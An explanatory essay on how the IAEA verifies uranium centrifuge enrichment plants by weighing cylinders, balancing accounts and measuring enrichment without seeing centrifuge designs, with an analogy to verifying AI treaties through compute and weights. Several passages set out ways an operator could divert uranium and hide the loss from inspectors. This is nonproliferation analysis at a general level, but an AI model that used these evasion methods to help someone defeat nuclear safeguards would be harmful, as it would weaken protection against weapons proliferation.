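# Verifying uranium enrichment, and perhaps AI, by measurement without seeing the technology

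## What the inspector must find out and what the operator may hide

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most nuclear power stations depend on it for their fuel, but the same process can produce the explosive core of a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, therefore inspects enrichment plants in countries that have promised, under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), not to build nuclear weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Plant owners keep the design of their machines secret, so inspectors instead weigh uranium, measure how enriched it is, wipe surfaces for stray particles and make short unannounced visits to the halls that hold the machines. Governments that wanted to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty would face a similar problem, because AI developers also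 have technology they would not willingly show a foreign inspector. How far measurement could help with AI depends on what makes it work for uranium.

### How the same machines make fuel and bomb material

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.71% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope whose fission drives most reactors. The share of U-235 is the enrichment level, and most power reactors need fuel at 2 to 5%. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines enriched uranium below 20% as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched uranium (HEU). A country could make HEU into a nuclear explosive without enriching it further.

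The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to exploit their small difference in mass. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory training manual for IAEA inspectors, explains how the gas centrifuge does this. The plant uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas with mild heating. The gas enters a rotor, a thin-walled hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed inside an evacuated casing. The spin drives the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall and leaves the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in U-235. A vertical circulation carries the richer gas to one end of the rotor and the poorer gas to the other, where stationary tubes called scoops draw off the two streams.

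A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. In Whitaker's worked example, the ratio of U-235 to uranium-238 is 1.5 times as high in the enriched stream as in the depleted one. Natural uranium enters the machine at 0.71% U-235 and leaves at 0.87% in the enriched stream and 0.58% in the depleted one. Operators therefore pipe centrifuges into a cascade, a series of stages in which the enriched gas moves up to the next stage and the depleted gas drops back to the one before. Eleven stages yield a product of 2.87% at the top and a depleted stream, the tails, of 0.26% at the bottom. Each machine handles under 2 kg of uranium a day, so every stage needs many machines side by side. To deliver 80 kg of product a day, the cascade in the example needs 7,896 centrifuges, only 102 of them in the top stage.

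The centrifuges used to enrich uranium to 3% will enrich it further if they are fed the 3% gas. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a cascade for reactor fuel differs from one for weapons in how the operator connects the machines. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) simulates how a country might turn a first-generation centrifuge plant to weapons use. The country could run the product through the cascades again in batches or join cascades together, starting from either natural or already enriched uranium. Either change might take effect quickly. According to Whitaker, a centrifuge cascade settles into steady operation in about an hour, compared with 10 to 40 days for gaseous diffusion, the older technology that centrifuges have replaced.

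The effort that enrichment takes has its own unit, the separative work unit (SWU). Kilograms of product would be a poor yardstick, since a kilogram at 90% takes far more work than a kilogram at 3%, and squeezing more U-235 out of the tails takes work too. The SWU rests on what engineers call the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of U-235. The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows without limit as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. It has no physical interpretation and is unrelated to price. Separative work equals the product's mass times its value, plus the same for the tails, minus the same for the feed, with masses in kilograms. In Whitaker's example, a plant splits 5.98 kg of natural uranium into 1 kg of product at 3% U-235 and 4.98 kg of tails at 0.25%. The values are 3.268 for the product, 5.959 for the tails and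 4.870 for the feed, so the work is 3.82 SWU.

By Whitaker's rule of thumb, producing a kilogram of 90% HEU takes about 200 SWU and 200 kg of natural uranium. Producing what the IAEA reckons is enough for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU. Small centrifuges deliver 5 to 30 SWU a year each, so about 170 to 1,000 of them could do this in a year. Commercial plants are much larger. Whitaker lists the plant at Gronau in Germany with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year in 2015, which is 5,000 SWU every eleven hours. No operator could re-pipe a whole plant overnight, but 1.5% of Gronau's capacity, suitably connected, could produce enough for a weapon in a month.

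The SWU also matters for inspection because it measures a plant's capacity without describing its machines. A plant with many short rotors may have the same capacity as one with a few long rotors.

### Three kinds of cheating

The IAEA's 2019 guide for designers and operators, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, sets out what inspectors have to detect.

The operator may divert declared uranium by removing some of the plant's natural, depleted or low-enriched UF6 and concealing the loss. LEU can't be used directly in a bomb, but a small hidden plant could enrich it further. On Whitaker's figures, about 60% of the separative work needed to make 90% HEU is already done by the time the uranium reaches 3%.

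The operator may enrich undeclared feed by putting unrecorded cylinders of UF6 into the process, producing extra LEU of the ordinary grade, and secretly removing it from the site. The books can still balance because they include neither the feed nor the product.

The operator may also enrich uranium beyond the declared maximum, especially to HEU. A plant that ships LEU by the tonne would need to hide only tens of kilograms.

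An operator doing any of this would also try to deceive the inspectors. The methods the IAEA expects include false reports of measurements and waste, miscalibrated scales and flow meters, and tampering with the inspectors' equipment. Its 2022 glossary also lists borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies.

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA uses thresholds. A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It allows for processing losses and is not the same as a critical mass. For HEU, it is 25 kg of contained U-235. For uranium containing less than 20% U-235, it is 75 kg of U-235, the amount in 2.5 tonnes of LEU at 3%.

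Each threshold has a deadline. In the 2001 edition of the glossary the IAEA tied the deadlines to conversion time, its estimate of how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU (20% U-235 or more) | 25 kg U-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a pure compound | One month |
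| LEU, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg U-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

These estimates assume that a country already has the conversion plants, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. This is far too pessimistic for most countries most of the time, and the 2001 edition allowed more time for detection wherever the IAEA had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 2022 edition keeps the quantities and conversion times but treats detection time as one planning parameter in an approach that the IAEA tailors to each country. For enrichment plants, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, gives the classic goals of detecting the diversion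 of 75 kg of U-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium within a year, and the production and diversion of 25 kg of U-235 in HEU within a month.

### What the operator may keep from view

The commercial secret of a centrifuge is in a few moving parts. Whitaker writes that designers want the fastest and longest rotor at the lowest price, because separative capacity grows in proportion to the rotor's length and climbs steeply with its speed. But a faster rotor needs a wall that is stronger for its weight, and UF6 is so corrosive that few materials are suitable. A long rotor also passes through resonances as it speeds up, and can shake itself to pieces unless the bearings damp the vibration. A company that has solved these problems can sell enrichment more cheaply than one that has not.

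The secrecy has a second purpose, because a government that wanted a clandestine plant would have to solve the same problems. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, and if they learned how to build a good rotor through their work, safeguards could spread the technology whose misuse they exist to detect. Durst and colleagues treat the design of the rotors, scoops, bearings and magnetic drives as sensitive for both reasons. They treat the operating conditions the same way, and advise designers to shield the displays of process instruments from visitors who have no agreement with the operator to see them.

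In the same guide they write that the IAEA "DOES NOT NEED" (their capitals) to verify the sensitive internal details of rotors, bearings, scoops and housings. Their reasoning holds up well against the three kinds of cheating. Diverted uranium leaves in a cylinder. Undeclared feed has to enter through a pipe or a feed station. Producing HEU requires changing how pipes link the cascades or passing the gas through them repeatedly, and it leaves highly enriched gas in pipework outside the machines. Knowing everything about the bottom bearing would not help an inspector notice any of this. The inspector does need to trace the pipes, walk the hall from end to end and confirm the extent of the plant, and Durst and colleagues insist on this access as firmly as on the secrecy.

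A plant's capacity is harder to verify when the centrifuge casings stay closed. According to the IAEA, inspectors at some plants compare the declared flows of uranium with the separative work the plant is designed to perform. An operator who understated the output of each centrifuge would have spare capacity to enrich undeclared uranium.

The legal basis for this division between open and closed is a model text that the IAEA uses in negotiating safeguards agreements with NPT members that have no nuclear weapons. It is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Its drafters protected technology in several places:

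- Under paragraph 5 the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may not pass on what it learns except, within limits, to its own governing board and to staff who need the information.
- Under paragraph 8 it may ask only for the minimum of information that it needs to do its job. If a country regards a design as particularly sensitive, inspectors study the documents on the country's own premises and the papers never travel to Vienna.
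- Under paragraph 9 a country can object to individual inspectors.
- Under paragraph 76 routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and to the accounting records.

The boldest of these provisions is in paragraph 46. Safeguards divide a plant into material balance areas, zones for which the operator keeps a separate account of the uranium that enters, leaves and remains. At a country's request, the IAEA may draw a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors measure the uranium that crosses the area's boundary, and the account must balance whatever happens inside. This arrangement is strong against theft of declared uranium. It is weaker against an operator who adds a hidden opening and feeds in uranium from outside the accounts, which is one reason the IAEA sought access to centrifuge halls.

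Countries cannot use secrecy to defeat the inspection. They must tell the IAEA a facility's nominal capacity, its general layout, and the form and flow of its nuclear material. If a country restricts access further because of unusual circumstances, it must agree to arrangements that still let the IAEA do its work. If the IAEA finds that it cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its governing board can act without proof that a diversion took place. The same principle applies to managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits such as fixed routes or covers over equipment. Durst and colleagues warn that if an operator conceals too much, inspectors may be unable to reach their objective, and the matter may then go to the board.

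### When a measurement can stand in for sight

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A computer adjusts the weights repeatedly during training until the model performs well, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. The algorithms are the structure of the model and the procedures for training and running it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training uses. Like the SWU, it measures effort without describing the design. The outputs are what the finished model returns to its users, such as text, program code or commands to other software. Developers sell the outputs, and some also release their weights to the public. The others guard their weights and algorithms closely, and often their training data and the exact scale of their training runs too. Their reasons resemble those of the centrifuge makers, since a leak would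 help competitors and might also give others a dangerous capability. Stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen centrifuge drawing, because they are the finished product and need only computers to run on, while the drawing is of no use until someone builds a factory.

Whether an inspector can rely on a measurement, in either field, and leave the technology closed turns on four tests.

1. **The rule must concern the thing measured.** Safeguards commitments come down to kilograms of uranium and percentages of U-235, and scales and spectrometers read exactly those. If the NPT had banned rotors above a certain quality, inspectors would have to open the casings. A ceiling on training compute is likewise a rule about something countable. A ban on models that could help a terrorist is a rule about ability, and a count of operations bears on it only so far as compute predicts what a model can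 do.

2. **The quantity must be hard to fake.** Uranium helps here, because it has weight and emits radiation that depends on its isotopes. Even so, the operator owns the main scales and prepares the cylinders. The IAEA therefore watches the calibration of the operator's instruments, brings its own load cells and gamma detectors, picks cylinders at random and seals those it has checked. A reading from an instrument that only the operator controls is a declaration and no more.

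3. **The reading must disclose little about the design.** The weight of a cylinder tells an inspector nothing about a rotor. Other instruments are less discreet. Durst and colleagues describe a laser scanner that maps a plant's interior so that inspectors can spot changes in the piping, and its images are sharp enough to capture intricate design details. The scanner is useful for the inspection and hazardous to the secret at once, so the operator and the inspectors have to settle who holds the data.

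4. **Something else must cover the undeclared routes.** A perfect measurement at a declared point leaves open what happens at another pipe or another site. The IAEA learned this in the early 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in countries whose declared plants were under safeguards. Its answer, in 1997, was the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement with broader rights to information and access. A country that accepts it must declare, among much else, where it manufactures centrifuge rotor tubes, even if no uranium has ever been there.

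## Weighing the uranium and balancing the books

At a declared plant, most of the inspectors' work is material accountancy, which means checking that the uranium the plant has received equals the uranium it has shipped plus the uranium still on site. This is the main defence against an operator who removes declared uranium. It hardly involves the centrifuges, because uranium enters and leaves the plant in steel cylinders that inspectors can weigh.

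### From the cylinder to the ledger

Accounting for the uranium starts with dividing the plant into material balance areas. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, an enrichment plant may have separate areas for receipts and shipments, the enrichment process, weighing and sampling, and waste. Key measurement points are the places where uranium is in a measurable form, such as the scales in the cylinder store.

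The centrifuges in the process area contain little uranium. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes a model plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes SWU (4 million SWU) a year, which was Gronau's capacity in 2015 and is enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. The paper assumes 80,000 centrifuges, each with 10 g of uranium inside it and another 10 g in its pipes. The whole process therefore holds about 1.6 tonnes at a time, while thousands of tonnes pass through it every year. Inspectors can measure nearly all the uranium as it enters or leaves.

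The operator keeps two kinds of records. Accounting records give the uranium and U-235 in every batch and the date of each movement between areas. Operating records hold the evidence behind those entries, such as calibration data, laboratory results and explanations of accidental losses. The national authority uses these records to report changes in the stock to the IAEA, often monthly, and to send a full list once a year. When a cylinder arrives, the operator also compares its contents with the sender's figures. The IAEA tracks these shipper/receiver differences because a series of small ones in the same direction might conceal a loss.

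Inspectors are absent most of the time, so a dishonest operator might try to adjust the figures before they arrive. The electronic mailbox is meant to prevent this by making the operator commit to a figure before knowing whether anyone will check it. Soon after filling or disconnecting a cylinder, for example within a day, the operator enters its details in the mailbox and cannot take the entry back. The cylinder then stays in an agreed place for an agreed time in case the inspectors choose to check it.

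The IAEA aims to have all the flow of uranium available for checking and to check at least 20% of it, chosen at random. If inspectors examine a fifth of the cylinders and recognise any false one they examine, they have a 20% chance of finding a single cylinder that the operator has falsified. Their chance of finding at least one is 49% (1 − 0.8³) if three are false and 89% if ten are. Durst and colleagues report that the IAEA's criteria specify a detection probability of 50% for incoming feed cylinders.

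An operator could respond by taking a little uranium from many cylinders instead of everything from one. The IAEA therefore plans for three sizes of falsification. A gross defect is a cylinder with all or most of its uranium missing, a partial defect is one with some missing, and a bias defect is a very small shortfall, perhaps repeated many times. A quick measurement will reveal an empty cylinder, but finding a bias defect takes slow, accurate laboratory analysis, so inspectors make many quick measurements and a few accurate ones.

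Once inspectors have checked a cylinder, they may seal it so that they need not measure it again. The usual seal is a metal cap, fitted over the valve cover at one end and the drain plug at the other. At later inspections, they concentrate on cylinders with no seal or a damaged one, and replace a random selection of the intact seals to look for tampering. Tails take the most work, because a plant may keep thousands of cylinders of them for years. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA replaces hundreds of seals in a single yearly inventory, and that it has proposed sealing cylinders in groups.

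Inspectors either come every month on a fixed schedule or make random visits at short notice, three to six times a year according to Durst and colleagues. Random visits combined with a mailbox can achieve the same coverage with fewer days of inspection. Once a year the operator takes a full inventory and the inspectors verify it, which at a large plant may take ten inspectors five working days. Stopping the centrifuges for this would be uneconomic, so the operator may instead replace the cylinders connected to the process with ones already checked, and the inspectors can then measure the cylinders that were removed. Uranium that has settled in pipes and traps is harder to account for, and inspectors may have to estimate it by measuring its radiation from outside.

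### How accurate the weighing is

The operator's own scales are usually the best instruments on site, and the IAEA prefers to use them. Inspectors guard against a false scale by asking the operator to weigh certified standards, which the IAEA can keep at the plant under its own seal. They can also bring portable load cells, sensors that turn the force of a weight into an electrical signal. Some sit under a platform and others hang from a crane.

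The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives the accuracy that plants and inspectors should achieve under ordinary working conditions. The target standard uncertainty is 0.01% for large gyroscopic scales, which weigh loads of 6 to 15 tonnes, and 0.07% for load cells, though the error of a crane-mounted cell may double outdoors. For a 12-tonne load, the target is about 1.2 kg with the gyroscopic scales and 8.4 kg with load cells.

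In 2009, Durst and colleagues reported that the portable load-cell system was accurate only to within 1 to 5% of total weight, or 120 to 600 kg on the same load. Part of the difference from the IAEA's figure, which assumes a load of at least half the load cell's range, may come from using a cell far below its full range. The IAEA's figure is the better guide to what a well-run inspection can do, because the agency derives its target values chiefly from more than thirty years of paired results, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same item.

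### Watching the weights continuously

Cylinders connected to the process often already stand on load cells, because the operator needs to know when a feed cylinder is nearly empty or a product cylinder nearly full. Inspectors could record these weights continuously instead of weighing a sample of cylinders afterwards. Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues argue in *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2010) that such a record could help detect each of the main kinds of diversion.

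As a feed cylinder becomes lighter, the product and tails cylinders must together become heavier at the same rate. In each of the model plant's eight identical units, the feed cylinders would lose about 87 kg of uranium an hour at full output, while the product cylinders gained 8 kg and the tails cylinders 79 kg. If the operator drew off 1 kg an hour through a hidden outlet, the product and tails cylinders would together gain about 1% less than the feed cylinders lost. By the time a 12-tonne load of UF6 ran out, after about four days, more than 90 kg of uranium would be missing, over ten times the load-cell error on such a load.

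The load cells belong to the operator, so, as Goldston and colleagues point out, detection would depend on data from instruments the IAEA does not fully control. They suggest adding flow meters under IAEA seal to the pipes that serve each unit. Even then, an operator could report that a unit was out of service for maintenance, and an unchanging weight would look normal.

### Material unaccounted for

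At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the inspectors compare the stock that ought to be present with the stock they find. The difference is material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. A positive MUF means an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain. In a store of sealed items, MUF should be zero, and any other value indicates a mistake or something more serious. At an enrichment plant, it is almost never zero, because every term contains measurement error.

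The IAEA calculates this balance twice, once for total uranium and once for U-235. A balance of total uranium alone would be easy to cheat. An operator could remove a tonne of product at 5.05% and replace it with a tonne of tails at 0.29%. The total would still balance, but the plant would have lost 47.6 kg of U-235.

Inspectors judge a MUF against its standard deviation, σMUF, which they calculate from the errors in all the measurements used to compute the MUF. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and tend to cancel, while systematic errors shift a whole series of measurements in the same direction. The IAEA's target for load cells is 0.05% random error and 0.05% systematic error, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares.

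Random and systematic errors add up very differently over a year. Suppose a plant receives 750 cylinders in that time, each holding 12 tonnes of UF6, and weighs them all with load cells. Ignoring the weight of the steel cylinders, each kind of error is about 6 kg per cylinder. Over the year, the random errors add up to about 160 kg (6 × √750) and the systematic error to 4,500 kg (6 × 750).

Much of that systematic error may cancel out of the balance. If one scale overstates every weight by 0.05%, it overstates the feed and the withdrawals alike, and the two errors offset each other. A bias does harm when it affects the streams differently, for instance when the feed and the tails are weighed on different scales, or when a laboratory uses a separate calibration for each level of enrichment.

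### A year's accounts for a large plant

The model plant enriches natural uranium at 0.71% to a product of 5.05% and leaves tails of 0.29%. Its capacity and these three percentages are enough to calculate all its flows. All the U-235 in the feed must end up in the product or the tails, so each kilogram of product requires

(5.05 − 0.29) / (0.71 − 0.29) = 11.33 kg of feed

and leaves 10.33 kg of tails. In the formula for separative work, the value function comes to 2.638 for the product, 5.806 for the tails and 4.870 for the feed. The work for each kilogram of product is therefore

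2.638 + (10.33 × 5.806) − (11.33 × 4.870) = 7.44 SWU

Dividing 4 million SWU by 7.44 SWU per kg gives about 538,000 kg of product a year, or about 45 tonnes a month, which agrees with Goldston and colleagues' figure.

| Stream | Uranium (tonnes a year) | U-235 share | U-235 (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 6,095 | 0.71% | 43.3 |
| Product | 538 | 5.05% | 27.2 |
| Tails | 5,557 | 0.29% | 16.1 |

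The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists an expected error of 0.2% in closing a material balance at uranium enrichment plants. For a plant with 43.3 tonnes of U-235 in its balance, that is about 87 kg, which is more than the 75 kg that counts as a significant quantity. About 1.5 tonnes of product, roughly what the plant makes in a day, contains 75 kg of U-235.

An error of this size seriously weakens the test. Suppose the IAEA set its alarm so that an honest operator would trigger it in one year out of twenty. With normally distributed errors, the threshold would be 1.645 standard deviations, or 142 kg. An operator who removed 75 kg in a year would have only about a 22% chance of triggering the alarm. The operator would have to remove about 285 kg, nearly four significant quantities, for that chance to reach 95%.

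A lower threshold would detect more diversions but also raise more false alarms at honest plants. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA may ask for extra checks when the MUF, or its running total over several periods, approaches 75 kg of U-235. If the figure stays at or above that level, the IAEA may declare an anomaly and report it to its governing board. With an error of 87 kg, an honest plant would show an apparent loss of more than 75 kg about one year in five.

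The IAEA set the 0.2% figure in the 1970s, based on what operators could then achieve, and has not revised it since. The 2022 target values allow a rough modern estimate. A good scale, with a systematic error of 0.01%, would misstate the U-235 in the year's feed by only 4 kg. Laboratory analysis of the enrichment adds more error, because its target for systematic error is 0.1% for natural and depleted UF6 and 0.05% for LEU. These errors come to about 43 kg of U-235 for the feed, 14 kg for the product and 16 kg for the tails, or about 48 kg combined if they are independent.

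With that error and the same rate of false alarms, the chance of detecting a loss of 75 kg rises to a little under half. The estimate leaves out sampling errors and uranium stuck in the pipes, which would lower the chance. It also assumes that each calibration lasts all year, and more frequent independent calibrations would raise the chance. On either figure, a yearly balance at a plant this large would not reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity.

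A careful operator would hide the loss. After removing 1.5 tonnes of product, the operator could overstate the uranium in the tails by the same weight, an increase of 0.03%. To balance the U-235 as well, the operator would have to raise the declared enrichment of the tails from 0.2900% to 0.2913%. Accurate laboratory analysis of samples could detect this, but portable instruments could not, and the false amounts would be spread over a year's worth of cylinders.

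An operator could also divert material year after year. The IAEA adds up successive MUFs to look for a trend, because a steady loss grows in proportion to the number of years, while the total of independent errors grows only with the square root. Suppose an operator removes 50 kg of U-235 a year from a plant with a yearly error of 87 kg. After eight years the loss is 400 kg, and the error of the total is about 245 kg. It takes that long for the total to have an even chance of crossing the alarm threshold, and by then more than five significant quantities are gone. A miscalibrated instrument would produce the same trend, so inspectors who found one would have to recalibrate and measure again before drawing a conclusion.

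### Comparing the flows with the plant's capacity

At some plants, inspectors add a SWU balance to the two uranium balances, which compares declared flows with design capacity. If the operator of a plant built for 4,000 tonnes SWU declares flows that account for only 3,800, the operator has to explain what happened to the remaining capacity.

The missing 200 tonnes SWU could produce about 27 tonnes a year of undeclared LEU at 5.05% enrichment, containing 18 significant quantities. One significant quantity takes about 11 tonnes SWU, less than 0.3% of the plant's capacity. To rule out diversion on that scale by this method alone, inspectors would have to know the plant's true capacity to within 0.3% and how much of it was idle because of breakdowns and maintenance. An ordinary SWU balance is therefore more useful for detecting large misuse than small misuse.

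The comparison also depends on the operator declaring its capacity honestly. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes Marvin Miller's review of centrifuge safeguards. Miller found that the IAEA could not then verify the capacity an operator declared, and warned that an operator who had understated it could use the spare capacity between the inspectors' monthly visits.

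Checking the capacity more closely would reveal the average capacity per machine, because an inspector who has counted the centrifuges can divide the total by their number. In the model plant, 4 million SWU spread over 80,000 machines is 50 SWU each. A competitor would like to know that figure to judge how good the machine is, but could not build one from it, because the average does not reveal the rotor's dimensions, wall material or bearings.

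Continuous monitoring would disclose more, because load-cell data combined with enrichment readings could show each unit's output from hour to hour. An expert might infer from this how often machines fail or how well the operator runs them. The IAEA's 2019 guide suggests that inspectors could review sensitive data with the plant's staff present, so the data need not leave the site. The operator and the IAEA would also have to agree which readings to share. A count of cylinders and a yearly total need much less negotiation, but they make it easier to hide production.

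### Uranium that never enters the books

Even perfect measurements would leave one gap in the accounts. Suppose an operator brings in a quantity of uranium, U, without recording it, enriches it, and removes all the resulting product and tails. The true increases are then X + U and the true decreases Y + U. In the equation for MUF the two additions cancel:

(PB + X + U) − (Y + U) − PE = (PB + X − Y) − PE

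The U-235 balance also shows no discrepancy, because the U-235 that came in secretly has gone out again. Better scales would not help, because no one presents the extra cylinders for weighing.

This is a practical worry because the quantities are small. To produce one significant quantity in LEU, the model plant would need about 17 tonnes of natural uranium. That is about 25 tonnes of UF6, or little more than two of the 12-tonne loads in the earlier example, and the plant legitimately receives about 750 such loads a year. The operator would also have to find spare capacity, connect the cylinders unseen, and get both the product and the tails off the site.

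Inspectors can look for evidence of each of those steps outside the accounts. Continuous load-cell records would show an extra cylinder at a monitored station. Cameras or an automated tracking system could detect a cylinder with no entry in the mailbox. But if the operator has installed a hidden feed point inside the cascade hall, the uranium bypasses the monitored stations, and inspectors have to go into the hall and trace the pipes.

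## Measuring how enriched the uranium is

A scale shows how much uranium a cylinder holds but not how much of it is U-235. Inspectors need the enrichment level to complete the U-235 balance and to find out whether a plant is making HEU, which a scale can't distinguish from reactor fuel. To measure it, they can send a sample to a laboratory, hold a radiation detector against a cylinder, or fix a detector to a pipe and leave it running. The errors given for these methods are relative, so an error of 1% on uranium enriched to 4% is 0.04 percentage points.

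### Samples and handheld detectors

For a laboratory measurement, an inspector takes a little UF6 from a cylinder or process pipe and ships it to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. A mass spectrometer there turns the uranium into ions, sorts them by mass and compares the amounts of each isotope. The IAEA's target for systematic error in LEU is 0.05% of the measured enrichment, or 0.002 percentage points for uranium enriched to 4%. However, the IAEA says results take three weeks or longer, mostly because of shipping, which is long compared with its traditional goal of detecting a significant quantity of HEU within one month. A sample also shows only what was in the pipe or cylinder when the inspector took it.

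UF6 samples are awkward to ship because UF6 is so reactive. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency developed the Cristallini method to solve this. Alumina pellets in a small tube capture the UF6 and hold up to a few hundred milligrams of uranium as a stable solid. When laboratories compared this with the standard method in 2016, the isotope ratios differed by about 0.01 to 0.02% in some test samples and by less than 0.005% in others. Nobody could explain the difference, but it is far too small to matter for checking a declared enrichment.

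A handheld detector measures enrichment in minutes. U-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and solid uranium absorbs its own gamma rays so strongly that only those from roughly the outermost centimetre escape. Adding uranium behind that layer doesn't change the count, so the count depends on the enrichment and not on the amount. A thicker steel wall between the uranium and the detector absorbs more gamma rays and makes the uranium seem less enriched, so the inspector measures the wall's thickness with an ultrasonic gauge and corrects for it.

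*Viability Study for an Unattended UF6 Cylinder Verification Station* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2016) gives the IAEA's target errors for a five-minute handheld reading of a product cylinder as 5.4% with a high-resolution germanium detector and 5.8% with a cheaper sodium-iodide one. Both are about a hundred times the laboratory figure, though inspectors' errors are often smaller in practice. The more serious weakness is that the detector measures less than 1% of the cylinder's contents, so an operator could hide depleted uranium behind an outer layer of the declared product.

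### Monitors that could only confirm LEU

A detector on a pipe could monitor all the gas that passes, but enrichment is harder to measure in a gas than in a solid. According to *Design considerations for instrumentation to monitor the enrichment of gaseous UF6*, UF6 at a pressure of tens of Torr (the atmosphere is 760 Torr) would have to be about 350 metres deep before adding more gas stopped raising the count. In a real pipe, a higher count may mean more enriched gas or a larger amount of gas, so the instrument has to measure the total uranium separately.

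The Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM) did this by X-ray fluorescence, in which radiation from a source makes uranium atoms emit X-rays. Baker, Dekker and colleagues worked for Urenco, which runs enrichment plants in several European countries. Their paper, *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (1994), reports that inspectors used the CHEM during visits to the centrifuge halls at Capenhurst in England to confirm that the pipes held LEU. They complain that this generation of instruments often needed liquid nitrogen for cooling and took up a lot of inspectors' time, and that narrow pipes coated with uranium deposits spoiled the readings. Close, Johnson and colleagues describe a CHEM at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, where the IAEA was checking that the United States was diluting surplus HEU to LEU.

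The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) stayed on the pipe and counted the 186-keV gamma rays. It determined the gas pressure by passing X-rays from a radioactive cadmium source through the pipe and measuring how many the gas absorbed. It confirmed LEU only if its estimate of the enrichment, plus three standard deviations, was below the limit. From July 1992, Baker and colleagues ran eight detectors at Capenhurst, each on the product pipe of one cascade. The monitors confirmed LEU while the cascades were running and detected interruptions in the gas flow. On one pipe, though, uranium deposited on the wall gave more than twice as much signal as the gas, so the calibration had to change.

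CEMO could do little more than distinguish uranium enriched to about 4% from uranium enriched above 20%. Figures in *From the Lab to the Real World* (Lombardi, 2012), a doctoral thesis on enrichment monitors, explain why. An aluminium pipe with 5 mm walls weakens the cadmium source's X-rays about a thousandfold, while the UF6 inside, at 5 Torr, absorbs only about 6% of what remains. A wall 0.1 mm thicker than that of the pipe used for calibration would absorb a further 13%, more than twice the effect of the gas. Manufacturers typically guarantee a 4 mm wall only to within 0.4 mm.

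Secrecy also reduced accuracy. *New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants* (2008) attributes CEMO's limits partly to the treatment of gas density and pressure as confidential. The cadmium source also lost half its strength every 15 months and had to be replaced, with a new calibration each time.

| Monitor | How it measures total uranium | Usual position | Answer at a centrifuge plant |
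|---|---|---|---|
| CHEM | X-ray fluorescence | Cascade pipes, during visits | LEU confirmed or not |
| CEMO | Absorption of X-rays | Low-pressure pipe from one or several cascades | LEU confirmed or not |
| On-Line Enrichment Monitor | Pressure and temperature | High-pressure pipe from a whole unit | Enrichment in per cent |

### The On-Line Enrichment Monitor

The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM), which US national laboratories developed for the IAEA, needs no radioactive source. It sits outside the centrifuge hall on a unit header, a pipe that carries the combined gas of many cascades, after a pump has compressed the gas from a few Torr to about 40. According to *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016), the designers chose this spot because the denser gas emits more gamma rays and because operators are less protective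 of its pressure than of the pressure nearer the centrifuges.

A sodium-iodide crystal beside the pipe gives a flash of light when a gamma ray strikes it, and the brightness of the flash indicates the gamma ray's energy. Lead or similar shielding keeps out much of the radiation from the room. Every ten minutes the instrument stores a spectrum, which is a count of flashes at each energy, and adds up the part that belongs to U-235. Meanwhile it reads the pressure and temperature about every ten seconds. These give the density of the gas, which rises with pressure and falls with absolute temperature. At 40 Torr and 25 °C, a cubic metre of UF6 weighs about 0.757 kg. The enrichment is then

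E = K (R − B) / ρ

where E is the enrichment in per cent, R the total count per second, B the background count and ρ the density in kilograms per cubic metre. K is a constant that depends on the pipe and the detector. For the steel pipe that March-Leuba and colleagues tested, with the wider of their two energy ranges, it is 0.2114.

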